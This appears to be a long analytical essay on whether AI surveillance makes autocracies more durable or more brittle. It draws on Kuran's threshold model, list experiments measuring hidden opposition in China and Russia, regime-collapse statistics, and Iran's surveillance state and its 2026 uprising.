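*F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the social reward for siding with the government. Each grows with that side's share of support. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer someone's public position is to their private one. The model leaves out the benefits of a successful revolution because one more protester hardly affects the outcome. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the left side overtakes the right, which is the share of people who must join the opposition before that person will.

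In *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies the model to Eastern Europe, Kuran imagined ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 percent are protesting. The next two each need to see 20 percent, so nobody follows. But if the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins and raises the total to 20 percent. The third person then joins, which makes it 30 percent and brings in the fourth. The protest grows this way until it reaches 90 percent.

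A fall in the average threshold from 47 to 46 percent was enough to start this revolution, and no opinion survey could detect a change that small. A much larger change can have no effect. If the fourth to ninth people became so angry that their thresholds fell to 20 percent, the average would drop to 26 percent, but the protest would still stop at 10 percent because nobody would go second. Kuran concluded that private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. He cited research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

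### What surveillance should do to the thresholds

Surveillance makes it more dangerous to belong to a small opposition, so it should raise thresholds and widen the gap between public and private opinion. But higher thresholds also make a revolt harder to start. Kuran combined the two effects in revolutionary potential, which is the share of people who would change sides in a revolution minus how much the opposition's expected share must rise to start one. In one of his examples, 80 percent would change sides, but only once people expected more than half to do so, so the potential is 0.3. In another, everybody would change sides once the expected share reached just over 20 percent, so the potential is 0.8.

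Surveillance on its own should push a country towards the first example. The rise needed to set off a revolt affects the crisis rate, while the share of people who would change sides affects the chance of collapse given a crisis. Kuran's model therefore supports only part of the brittle camp's argument. It implies fewer crises under surveillance, but a regime becomes more likely to fall in a crisis only if anger builds up while people stay silent, or if something lowers everyone's threshold at once. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect thresholds to drop this way when people watch the surveillance system fail.

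People who think AI makes autocracies durable could predict either of two things. Private support might hold up because the government learns what people want and provides it, in which case the gap should stay narrow. Or discontent might be widespread, but people might be unable to act on it together. In the ten-person country, if the police arrest the one person who would protest alone, lowering the second person's threshold to 10 percent changes nothing. Censorship could have the same effect, because people can follow others only if they know what the others are doing, a condition that *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions* emphasises. A wide gap would count against the first prediction but fit the second.

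### Asking people what they will not say

Researchers estimate private opinion with list experiments. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in one group see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

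Suppose the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.45. The difference is 0.65, so about 65 percent support the leader. If 92 percent claim to support him when asked directly, the gap is 27 points. A person's answer reveals that they don't support the leader only if they agree with none of the four statements, so researchers try to choose harmless statements such that few people would reject all of them.

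*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found the widest gap between direct answers and list-experiment estimates. It used two online surveys, in June and November 2020, with quotas to match the census by age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi, 91 percent said the government worked for the people, and 86 percent said China's system of government was better than any other they could think of. In the list experiments, these figures were 65 to 70 percent, about 65 percent and just over 50 percent, respectively.

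Other researchers found smaller gaps. Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into the Chinese part of the World Values Survey and found only slightly more distrust of the central government than people admitted directly. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked about trust in central and local government. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments on common measures of support for the regime. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 percent, compared with 87 percent when people were asked directly.

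| Study | Country | Sample | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | China, 2012–13 | National, face to face | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang | China | 1,602 people online | 5 to 14 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | China | Online, mostly younger, urban and educated | 16 to 22 |
| Carter and colleagues | China, 2020 | Two online surveys of about 2,000 each | 25.5 or 28.5 on average (they give both figures) |
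| Frye and colleagues | Russia, 2015 | National | 7 |

Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 21 studies and found that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average. The gaps found in China are larger, but the government there still has majority support. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites four recent list experiments in which support for national leaders or the central government ranges from 62 to 77 percent.

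Carter and colleagues also found a hint that repression widens the gap. When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority group, to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, their estimated support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. The brittle camp would expect this, because minorities face much heavier policing and surveillance. But their treatment also differs from that of the Han in many other ways, and a survey of 2,000 people that matched the population would include fewer than 200 of them.

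### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the differences between the studies come from their design. Carter and colleagues point out that Tang's harmless statements, such as attending a sports match once a week, were easy to verify, which made it easier to work out someone's answer to the sensitive statement. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys also report that people sometimes count statements on their fingers. Tang's estimate of 4 points may therefore be too low.

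The gap can also come out too wide, because people may count less carefully when a list is longer. If the second group overlooks enough statements to lower its average by 0.10, estimated support falls by 10 points even though nobody has hidden anything. Researchers call this artificial deflation, and they test for it by adding a harmless statement whose true level of agreement they already know. When Frye and colleagues returned to Russia between late 2020 and mid-2022, the raw gap had grown to between 10 and 20 points. Their test lists also produced estimates that were too low, so part of that gap may be artificial, and they were less certain of Putin's true support than before.

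Artificial deflation would lower agreement with any statement added to a list, so it cannot explain why more people admitted fear in the list experiments by Carter and colleagues than when asked directly. When asked directly, 8 percent of the people who were unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason, which is about 5 percent of all respondents. The list experiments put the share at nearly 40 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while someone who felt both could agree with the statement about fear on the list.

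Careless answers could produce such a gap, because they pull every estimate towards 50 percent. A person who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and that difference of 0.5 is counted as 50 percent support. If a fifth of respondents did this, true support of 94 percent would appear as 85 percent. That could account for all of the gap in Tang's study and in the first Russian one. But more than half of respondents would have to answer at random to bring 94 percent below 70, and Carter and colleagues found much the same results after excluding people who seemed inattentive.

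Fear can also hide part of the gap. People who suspect that the authorities can see their screen have reason to exaggerate their support even on a list, so Carter and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds. They note that support was lowest for the question that mentioned the leadership least directly, which they take as a sign of lingering caution. But the questions ranked in the same order when asked directly, and people may simply like Xi better than the system he runs. The estimates are also not a firm upper bound, because deflation would push them down.

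*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex 2021) looks for signs of fear in people's refusals to answer survey questions. In many autocracies, people skipped questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies did, so Shen and Truex doubt that citizens widely feign support for regimes they despise. They found more self-censorship where rulers face no electoral competition, as in China. But refusals are a weak test of fear, because a frightened person can give the answer the government wants, which attracts less attention than silence.

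### Does surveillance make people hide more?

None of the list experiments above compared places with more and less surveillance. The closest thing to a direct test is *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026), which surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. In 2019, the Kazakh government had briefly required internet users to install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic. Karpa reminded one randomly chosen group that the government might be able to see what they did online, assured another that encryption kept their answers confidential, and gave a third neither message. All three groups then answered questions about protest, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, and a harmless one about working long hours.

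The reminder raised the share of people who preferred not to answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points and had no effect on the harmless one. Most of the increase came from the question of whether protest for political change is justified, where refusals rose from 28.6 to 32.6 percent. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else.

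This supports the first step of the brittle camp's argument, since thinking about surveillance made people more guarded. But refusing to answer a question is different from feigning support. Among those who still answered the question about protest, the share who called it justified fell only from about 45 to 44 percent, so a pollster would have seen nearly the same balance of opinion. Respondents were also already living under surveillance, and a single reminder of it may affect people far less than years of cameras and arrests. The assurance of privacy had no measurable effect, which is a reason for caution about list experiments, since they also depend on people believing a promise of anonymity.

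### Signs outside surveys

People who would never criticise the government to an interviewer may still emigrate, move their savings abroad or use software to get round censorship. These actions could reveal hidden discontent, but people also take them for other reasons.

However unhappy people are, emigration rises when wages are higher abroad or another country relaxes its visa rules, and falls when their own government withholds passports. Emigration can also make a regime safer, because if the people with the lowest thresholds for protesting leave, nobody remains to start the protest that others would have joined.

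Capital flight may show that the rich expect trouble, but they also move money when they expect the currency to fall or can earn more elsewhere. Officials may send bribes abroad because they fear an investigation, which has little to do with whether the regime will last. Capital controls hide some of these flows, and most citizens have too little money to send any abroad.

Whether people use a virtual private network (VPN) is weak evidence of whether they are discontented. People use VPNs and other circumvention tools for work, games and foreign television as well as banned news, and those who don't use them may not know what they are missing. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Those who were temporarily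 encouraged to read it kept doing so after the encouragement ended, and their beliefs and attitudes changed substantially.

Emigration and VPN use would be more useful signs if researchers compared cities in the same country. Exchange rates and visa rules are the same in every city, so they would be less likely to explain a rise that occurred mainly where surveillance had expanded. Researchers would still need to check local wages and job losses.

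### What a repeated survey would have to show

A better test would run the same direct questions and list experiments in many cities, before and after some of them expanded surveillance. A single survey would not be enough, because discontent may already have been higher in the cities that went on to buy the most surveillance technology. The brittle camp and the two versions of the durable camp would each expect a different change in the cities that added surveillance, relative to the others.

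| Measure | Brittle | Durable because support holds | Durable because people cannot act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in direct questions | High or rising | High | High or rising |
| Support in list experiments | Falling, or lagging behind public support | Steady or rising | Falling, or lagging behind public support |
| Willingness to join if others do | High | Low | Low, or high with no way to see others join |

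The first two rows cannot distinguish the brittle view from the last version of the durable view, so the survey would also have to measure what people believe about each other. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026), participants thought other people were less tolerant of opposition to a law than they themselves were. If citizens of heavily surveilled cities underestimated how many others shared their complaints, and became much more willing to protest once they learned the true number, that would support the brittle view. Researchers would have to use list experiments to measure this willingness too, and asking about it could endanger respondents.

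Growing fear could also hide the effect of surveillance. Suppose true private support in one city stays at 60 percent while public support rises from 85 to 95 percent, so the real gap widens from 25 to 35 points. If people also become more cautious in the list experiment, its estimate might rise from 65 to 75 percent. The measured gap would then be 20 points both times, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that surveillance had no effect. Test lists with harmless statements would not reveal the error, because people have no reason to lie about those.

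Finally, the survey would have to be very large. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 points. Comparing the change in one set of cities with the change in another requires combining four such estimates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that surveillance widened the gap by 10 points, researchers would need about 50,000 interviews, compared with the roughly 4,000 that Carter and colleagues had. To detect a 5-point change, they would need about 200,000.

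## Has the yearly risk of collapse fallen?

The two camps ultimately disagree about collapses, which are easier to observe than hidden discontent. Autocracies fell somewhat less often between 2001 and 2017 than in the second half of the twentieth century, but only because there were fewer coups. In the main comparison across countries, digital repression was associated with fewer protests but not reliably with fewer collapses. So few regimes fell in those years that the researchers could have detected only a very large effect.

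### Fewer coups, but as many uprisings

Since 2000, protests have ended more autocracies than coups have, and Frantz and colleagues conclude that protests are now the main threat to dictators. But when coups become rare, the share of collapses due to protests rises even if protests bring down no more regimes than before.

Yearly risks avoid this problem. The catalogue that Geddes and colleagues compiled covers 4,587 country-years from 1946 to 2010, about 3,950 of them before 2001. The 198 collapses up to 2000 therefore imply a collapse risk of about 5 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent afterwards. Splitting both totals by the shares given earlier for coups and protests produces these rough figures:

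| Yearly risk of collapse through | 1946–2000 | 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Protests | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Everything else, such as lost elections and civil wars | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Total | 5.0% | 3.8% |

The whole decline in the yearly risk of collapse comes from a fall in coups. Protests ended regimes about as often after 2000 as before, even though digital repression was spreading. However, the rate after 2000 is based on only about ten collapses. The fall in coups is too large to be chance. The fall in the overall risk is less certain, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

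A change in the mix of autocracies could also lower the average risk. Geddes and colleagues found that military regimes fall at a rate of about 13 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent, and that military regimes have become less common since the 1980s. If military regimes shrank from 20 to 5 percent of all autocracies, while the rest kept falling at 4 percent a year, the average risk would drop from 5.8 to about 4.5 percent without any regime becoming safer. *Patterns of regime breakdown since the French revolution*, by Wig, Djuve and Knutsen, shows that the risk has also moved in cycles since long before computers existed. It finds that low income and slow growth predict breakdown, so fewer regimes may collapse in a prosperous decade.

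The average length of a regime seems to have risen by more than the fall in yearly risk can explain. Frantz and colleagues report that the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade before 2000 and for almost 25 years since. A fall in risk from 5 to 3.8 percent would raise a regime's expected life only from 20 years to 26. Some of the increase is probably because many autocracies began at independence around 1960 and could not have been 40 years old before 2000.

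Averages of this kind are also unstable. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, studied how long countries go without much change in their institutions, which is not the same as how long regimes survive. Most of these periods were short, but a few were so long that the average may never stabilize, however many periods researchers add.

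### What digital repression did to protest and collapse

Frantz and colleagues measured digital repression by combining six expert ratings of each government. The ratings cover how much it censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how often it filters or shuts down the internet, and how many people use platforms it controls. The ratings do not separate AI from cruder methods. One unit on the resulting index is about three-quarters of the gap between the average dictatorship and the average democracy.

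Frantz and colleagues compared each year's protests and collapses with the previous year's rating, because experts who rate a whole year know how that year ended. For instance, the experts gave Tunisia a much lower score for 2011 because censorship eased after protesters drove out its ruler, Zine Ben Ali.

In any given year, an autocracy had a 58 percent chance of at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more. When a regime's digital repression rose by one unit, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Nearly all the other statistical methods also showed a drop, but its size varied. It was 13 points in a simple linear model and 35 in a linear model that compared each regime only with itself.

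Cambodia shows the pattern and why it is hard to interpret. After a fraudulent election in 2013 brought thousands of people into the streets, the government blocked Facebook for a time, shut internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, which may have reduced protests more than the team did.

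The results for collapse are much weaker. They come from 82 regimes observed for a total of 929 years, during which 35 collapsed. (In all, 41 regimes collapsed in the period, but some cases lacked data.) The table shows the change in collapse risk for a one-unit rise in digital repression, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Change in yearly collapse risk | Confidence interval |
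|---|---|---|
| Between more and less repressive regimes | −1.2 points | −2.4 to −0.1 |
| Within the same regime over time | −0.4 points | −1.2 to +0.4 |

The difference between regimes, which Frantz and colleagues round to 1.3 percentage points, is large relative to a baseline risk of about 3.7 percent. However, they mark it as statistically significant in a table but call it insignificant in the text, and it did not hold up when they used other estimators. Of three probit models, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, two pointed to a lower risk and one to a higher risk, and none of the estimates was significant.

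Part of the difference may be due to how well organised the regimes were. A one-unit advantage in digital capacity, meaning the technical ability to censor or defend networks whether or not a government uses it, was associated with a risk 2 points lower. Having a supporting political party was associated with a risk 3.5 points lower. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for both, but other strengths are harder to measure. Following the same regime over time removes the effect of any strength that doesn't change, and doing this cut the estimate by more than two-thirds.

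The smaller estimate is close to zero, but digital repression may still have an effect. The estimate's confidence interval includes a reduction of 1.2 points, about a third of the baseline risk.

### Why fewer protests need not mean fewer collapses

A drop in protest without a clear drop in collapse does little to support the view that AI makes autocracies brittle, because the expected drop in collapse is too small for a study of this size to detect. A fall of 5 percentage points from 58 percent makes protest about 9 percent less likely. If protests cause 23 percent of collapses, and those collapses also become 9 percent rarer, the total risk of collapse falls by only 2 percent of its value, or about 0.08 percentage points.

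Elections ended as many regimes as protests did, and many of those elections took place amid mass protest. Adding all of the elections to the calculation raises the expected reduction to about 0.15 points, still far below the 1.2-point difference between regimes. Only the largest protest estimate, 35 points, would bring the expected reduction to about 1 point.

Those who argue that AI makes autocracies durable cannot treat evidence about protest as evidence about regime survival. If digital repression makes regimes much safer, most of the benefit probably comes from something else, such as watching insiders, winning elections or keeping small protests from growing.

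Those who think AI makes autocracies brittle expect fewer crises, each more likely to end in collapse, which would leave the yearly risk of collapse roughly unchanged. But the numbers, even taken at face value, imply only a slight rise in the chance that a crisis ends in collapse. If digital repression made crises 9 percent rarer and did not change the yearly risk of collapse, that chance would rise from 19 percent, the figure used earlier for an ordinary autocracy, to 21 percent, compared with 60 percent in the invented brittle regime.

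Violence could be another reason for the gap. Frantz and colleagues found that governments that stepped up digital repression also used more torture and political killing, perhaps because they could identify more targets. They note that such violence often raises the risk of collapse, which would offset some of the benefit of fewer protests. When they held violence constant, digital repression looked slightly more protective, but the estimate was still not statistically significant.

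### How many collapses would a test need?

A standard formula for survival studies gives the number of collapses, *D*, that researchers need in order to compare two equally large groups of regimes:

*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *HR*)²

*HR* is the hazard ratio, the collapse risk with heavy digital repression divided by the risk without it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If digital repression halves the risk, *HR* is 0.5 and *D* is 31.4 / 0.48, or about 65.

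If two equal-sized groups of autocracies have yearly collapse risks of 3.8 and 1.9 percent, the average risk is 2.85 percent a year. Observing 65 collapses would therefore take about 2,300 regime-years, or nearly 40 years of data on some 60 autocracies, and detecting a smaller effect would take far longer.

| If digital repression cuts the risk by | Collapses needed | Regime-years needed | Years, with 60 autocracies |
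|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 16 | 690 | 11 |
| Half | 65 | 2,300 | 38 |
| A third | 191 | 6,000 | 100 |
| A quarter | 379 | 11,400 | 190 |

The hypothetical durable regime had a collapse risk about three-quarters below that of an ordinary autocracy. An effect that large would probably have shown up in the existing data, which counts against the strongest version of the view that AI makes autocracies durable, at least for the technology of 2001 to 2017. But with 35 collapses, the chance of detecting a true halving of the risk was only slightly better than even. The difference between regimes is a reduction of about a third, which would take a century to confirm.

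Frantz and colleagues acknowledge that their data included too few collapses. They add that twice the data would probably make the difference between regimes significant if the pattern held. But the extra data would be needed to show whether it does.

Adding data from 2018 to 2026 helps somewhat. If the yearly risk stayed at 3.8 percent, about 20 more autocracies would have fallen in that period, bringing the total to about 60. That is almost enough to detect a halving of the risk if half of the regime-years involved heavy digital repression. If only a fifth did, researchers would need 102 collapses. They would need even more because collapses come in clusters. The regimes in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya all fell in 2011, and each uprising encouraged the next, so the three collapses are not independent evidence.

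Researchers cannot easily find more regimes to study. The 2026 Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a regular assessment of governments, counts 52 "hard-line autocracies", according to the development magazine D+C.

### How little one survivor proves

People often cite a single long-lived regime, usually China's, as evidence that surveillance works. Suppose AI either halves the collapse risk, from 3.8 to 1.9 percent, or does nothing. The probability of surviving any one year is then 98.1 percent if AI works and 96.2 percent if it does not. After *n* years in power, the likelihood ratio is

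(0.981 / 0.962)ⁿ

This ratio is about 1.2 after ten years and 1.8 after thirty. An observer who began with even odds would be 55 percent confident that AI works after ten years of survival, and 64 percent confident after thirty. Survival is even weaker evidence for choosing between the durable and brittle views, because both can expect AI to lower the risk. If the durable regime's risk is 1 percent and the brittle one's is 2.4 percent, as in the earlier table, the ratio in favour of durability is 1.15 after ten years and 1.5 after thirty.

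Only the years since a regime began to use AI should count as evidence that AI helps it survive. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but for most of that time it had no face recognition. Its survival through those decades suggests that it might have lasted without AI.

Several regimes together give better evidence than one. If ten of them use AI for ten years and all survive, the ratio in favour of AI halving the risk is about 7. One collapse among them would cut it to about 3.5. But the researchers must choose the ten before they know which survive, because a list of today's AI-using autocracies leaves out the ones that fell.

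These ratios also assume that every year carries the same risk, which is unlikely. *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found that institutions change more slowly than random drift would predict in stable autocracies, and faster than it would predict in destabilising ones. Most of the risk may therefore fall in a few bad years, and a long calm period would be little guide to how a regime would fare in them.

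### Counting regimes that have not fallen yet

Most of the autocracies that use AI heavily are still in power, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, because the record stops before the event being studied happens.

Suppose that, of ten invented regimes, four fell after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and six are still in power after 30. Averaging only the four that fell gives a lifespan of 12.5 years, which is far too short because it leaves out every long-lived regime. Including the other six as if they had fallen today raises the average to 23 years, which is still too short. A better method is to divide the four collapses by all 230 years of rule, which counts the survivors' years without guessing when they will fall. This gives a collapse risk of 1.7 percent a year and, if that risk stays constant, an expected lifespan of about 57 years.

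Leaving out countries whose institutions have not yet changed can make autocracies look less stable than they are. Uhlig and colleagues found that strongly autocratic countries kept the same institutions for longer between 1960 and 1990 than before, but that this stability has weakened since. That would count against the view that AI makes autocracies durable. But they excluded any country that had not yet changed by the end of their data. This probably removed more of the longest-lasting institutions from the latest period, when countries had had the least time to change.

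The opposite error overstates how much AI helps regimes survive. A regime that fell in 2005 could not have bought modern face-recognition systems, while every regime that owns them today survived at least until it bought them. If researchers label today's owners "AI autocracies" and count their years in power from their founding, they credit AI with decades of survival before it existed. Frantz and colleagues avoid this by scoring each regime separately for each year.

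### Do secure regimes repress more?

A regime's security can affect how much digital repression it uses, and this reverse causation could bias the comparison in either direction. Rich and well-organised governments can afford better systems, so digital repression may look more protective than it is. Frightened governments also buy more, as Chinese police forces did after local unrest, which makes digital repression look less protective, or even harmful to the regime. Using the previous year's rating deals with changes that follow a collapse, but not with cases where a ruler sees trouble coming and tightens control a year or two before he falls.

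Older features of a regime may explain both its repression and its survival. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) describes research by Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey, who traced the durability of some autocracies to their origins in revolution. The governments of China, Cuba and Iran all came out of revolutions and have high digital repression scores. In *Unconditional Loyalty* (2026), Alsaadi attributes the durability of autocracies run by an ethnic minority partly to that minority's fear of majority rule.

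The breadth of a regime's support may matter more than any technology it uses. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises a study of regimes since 1789, including democracies. With other factors held constant, the yearly probability of breakdown was about 10 percent for regimes that relied on one social group and less than 4 percent for those that relied on ten or more. The pattern also held among autocracies alone.

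Some argue that AI protects rulers by reducing the number of people they depend on, but depending on fewer people could also make a regime brittle. A ruler who needs fewer people may stop rewarding the others, and Kiflemariam and Knutsen warn that regimes with very small coalitions can appear stable but often collapse when one key group withdraws its support. An advocate of durability could reply that no ruler in the historical data was able to replace soldiers or officials with software, so the pattern may not apply to rulers who can.

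### What counts as a collapse

With so few collapses, decisions about borderline cases can change the result. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as ended when it loses an election and lets the winner take office, when force replaces it with a group that follows different rules, or when the rulers themselves change who may lead. They count foreign invasion as force.

Frantz and colleagues instead treated the American invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 as right-censoring, which reduced the number of collapses in their models from 37 to 35. This makes sense if the question is whether digital repression protects rulers from their own people. But Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one of the higher digital repression scores, so counting its fall would make digital repression look less protective.

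Changes of leader are harder to classify. In November 2017 the Zimbabwean army forced out Robert Mugabe, and his former vice-president took over. Frantz and colleagues list the regime as still in power. In Egypt, they record the fall of Hosni Mubarak in 2011 as the end of a regime that dated from 1952, even though the generals were back in power two years later. A researcher could defend the opposite decision in either case. Reclassifying four cases in the same direction would shift the collapse risk in their data by about 0.4 points, as much as the estimated effect of digital repression within regimes.

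Coups raise the same difficulty. Recent military rule in Burkina Faso and Niger began with coups against elected presidents, so those coups created autocracies rather than ending them. In Gabon, the commander of the presidential guard overthrew Ali Bongo in 2023, after Bongo's family had ruled for more than half a century. The rules count this as a change of leader if the commander belonged to the old inner circle, and as a collapse if he brought in a new ruling group. Researchers should classify cases like this before they look at how much surveillance each regime used, so that their expectations about AI don't influence the choice.

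## What has happened when surveilled states faced mass uprisings?

The two camps disagree most about how likely an autocracy is to collapse once a crisis begins, so an uprising against one that heavily surveils its people is more informative than years of calm. In January 2026, Iran's largest protests since the 1979 revolution spread to every province, even though the government had spent more than a decade building up cameras, phone tracking and facial recognition. The regime survived by shooting thousands of people, and there is little evidence that AI saved it. The governments of Bangladesh and Syria both fell in 2024, but neither relied much on AI.

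### How Iran watches its citizens

*Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (The Irish Times, 2026, first published in The New York Times) traces Iran's digital surveillance system back to around 2013, when the government was starting to build a national network that it could filter, monitor and cut off in an emergency. The government later added spyware and began linking each citizen's legal identity to their online activity. Iranians have to register their phones and SIM cards to use a mobile network, and security cameras, including privately owned ones, send live video to the government.

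*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) used leaked contracts to trace sales of FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program, to Iranian buyers with links to the Ministry of Intelligence and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the armed force that protects the regime. The software can also map a target's friends and relatives. One 2020 licence cost about €80,000 and let the buyer search recorded video and photographs for up to 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, for about €180,000, covered live identification from 200 cameras. These prices support the durable camp's argument about cost, since even a government under heavy sanctions could afford them.

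Iranian law requires women to cover their hair, and in the summer of 2022 the authorities announced they would use facial recognition to help enforce it. That September, Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab. Hundreds of people died when the government crushed the protests that followed. Experts still debate whether the police used facial recognition against those protesters, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, but AI-enabled cameras have since spread to major intersections and shopfronts.

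The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes how Iran was enforcing its veiling rules by 2024. The government flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for unveiled women, and it reportedly installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. Police and approved volunteers used an app called Nazer to report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women. The system texted each car's owner, warning that police would impound the car if the owner ignored the message.

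Many women still went out unveiled. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) notes that officials issued more than 97,500 warnings over the 2025 New Year holiday, and that in October a Tehran official announced a force of 80,000 volunteers to monitor compliance. Software can identify offenders with little labour, but punishing tens of thousands of them still takes people. Nobody has published a count of unveiled women that would show how many others the cameras deterred.

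### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar. They soon spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters began to demand the end of the regime. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first told officials to listen to the protesters. Some protesters received text messages saying that the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings". Researchers concluded that the government had most likely identified them through their phones' location data.

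The messages did not keep people at home. On the evening of 8 January, as millions took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told UN investigators they saw troops fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds in and around Tehran. The killing had largely ended the unrest by 19 January, according to *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (Strachota, 2026).

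The government probably lost much of its live tracking when it cut off the phones, because it could not locate people through phones that had no network connection. It evidently cared more about stopping protesters from contacting one another and from learning how many others had joined.

It is unclear whether facial recognition played any part in those two days. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, assumes the authorities were using FindFace, but nobody has been able to verify this. The evidence is better for the weeks that followed. Iranians and a government security official described interrogations based on facial recognition and phone data. The Standard's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters* cites an activist who said officials were searching footage from street cameras, shops and drones. One human rights organisation estimated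 the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February.

Some Iranians said the software had mistaken them for someone else. A report covered by Biometric Update, a trade news site, found that the authorities often combine ordinary camera footage with identity cards and SIM registrations. So many of the arrests may have needed little AI.

### How many people died

Estimates range from about 3,000 deaths to more than 30,000. On 21 January the government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documented at least 3,428 killings, and the group believed the real number to be much higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091, which would bring its total to about 23,300 if all were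 confirmed.

The higher figures come mostly from people with contacts in hospitals or the government. A surgeon in France told Euronews (2026) that forensic facilities had recorded at least 22,000 deaths. The Washington Times (2026), citing Time, attributes the figure of more than 30,000 to health ministry officials. Strachota describes about 13,000 deaths among demonstrators and 500 among the security forces as a moderate estimate.

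The low counts include only documented deaths, so they are probably minimums. The high counts depend on a few sources that outsiders cannot check, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the internet shutdown severely hampered efforts to corroborate killings. But even the government's figure is several times the number killed in 2022, although the state had far more cameras by 2026. This doesn't fit well with the claim that digital surveillance lets rulers replace mass violence with a few well-chosen arrests. The 2026 uprising was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show that surveillance made the violence worse.

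### The war that followed

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. Some Iranians celebrated in the streets, and President Trump urged them to take over their government. The Revolutionary Guards warned by text message that they would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy.

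Iran's regime was still in power in December. Inflation was above 70 percent and the government was considering rationing bread, but Bremmer saw no obvious sign that anyone was about to topple the regime from within (*How is Iran's regime still in power?*, 2026). Fighting with American forces around the Strait of Hormuz was at its most intense since the summer, according to Tellyn (*What We're Watching*, 2026). Former intelligence officials quoted by Perry thought the Guards might now dominate important decisions (*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, 2026). Even so, the same ruling group remains in charge, so the succession counts as a change of leader and not a collapse.

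The war is a poor test of whether Iranians could have overthrown the regime. Bombing weakens a government, but it also makes gathering outside dangerous, and tens of thousands of people were already in detention. If the regime had fallen in March, it probably wouldn't have counted as a domestic collapse under Frantz and colleagues' approach to foreign invasions.

The weeks from 28 December to mid-January are a better test, because the uprising was over well before the bombing began. Foreign pressure still played a part, since sanctions and Israel's air strikes of June 2025 had strained the country but also given the regime an enemy to blame. OSW (2026), the Polish think tank that published Strachota's analysis, found that the authorities kept the elite united and the security forces loyal by claiming to defend the country against outside interference.

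### How each camp can read Iran

Supporters of the durable view can point out that the regime survived its worst domestic crisis in nearly five decades, and can argue that surveillance will make the next one less likely. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how investigators can match digital traces with camera footage after a blackout and arrest people long after a protest has ended, which makes protesting more dangerous. But protesters already faced that danger after 2022, and a larger uprising came three years later.

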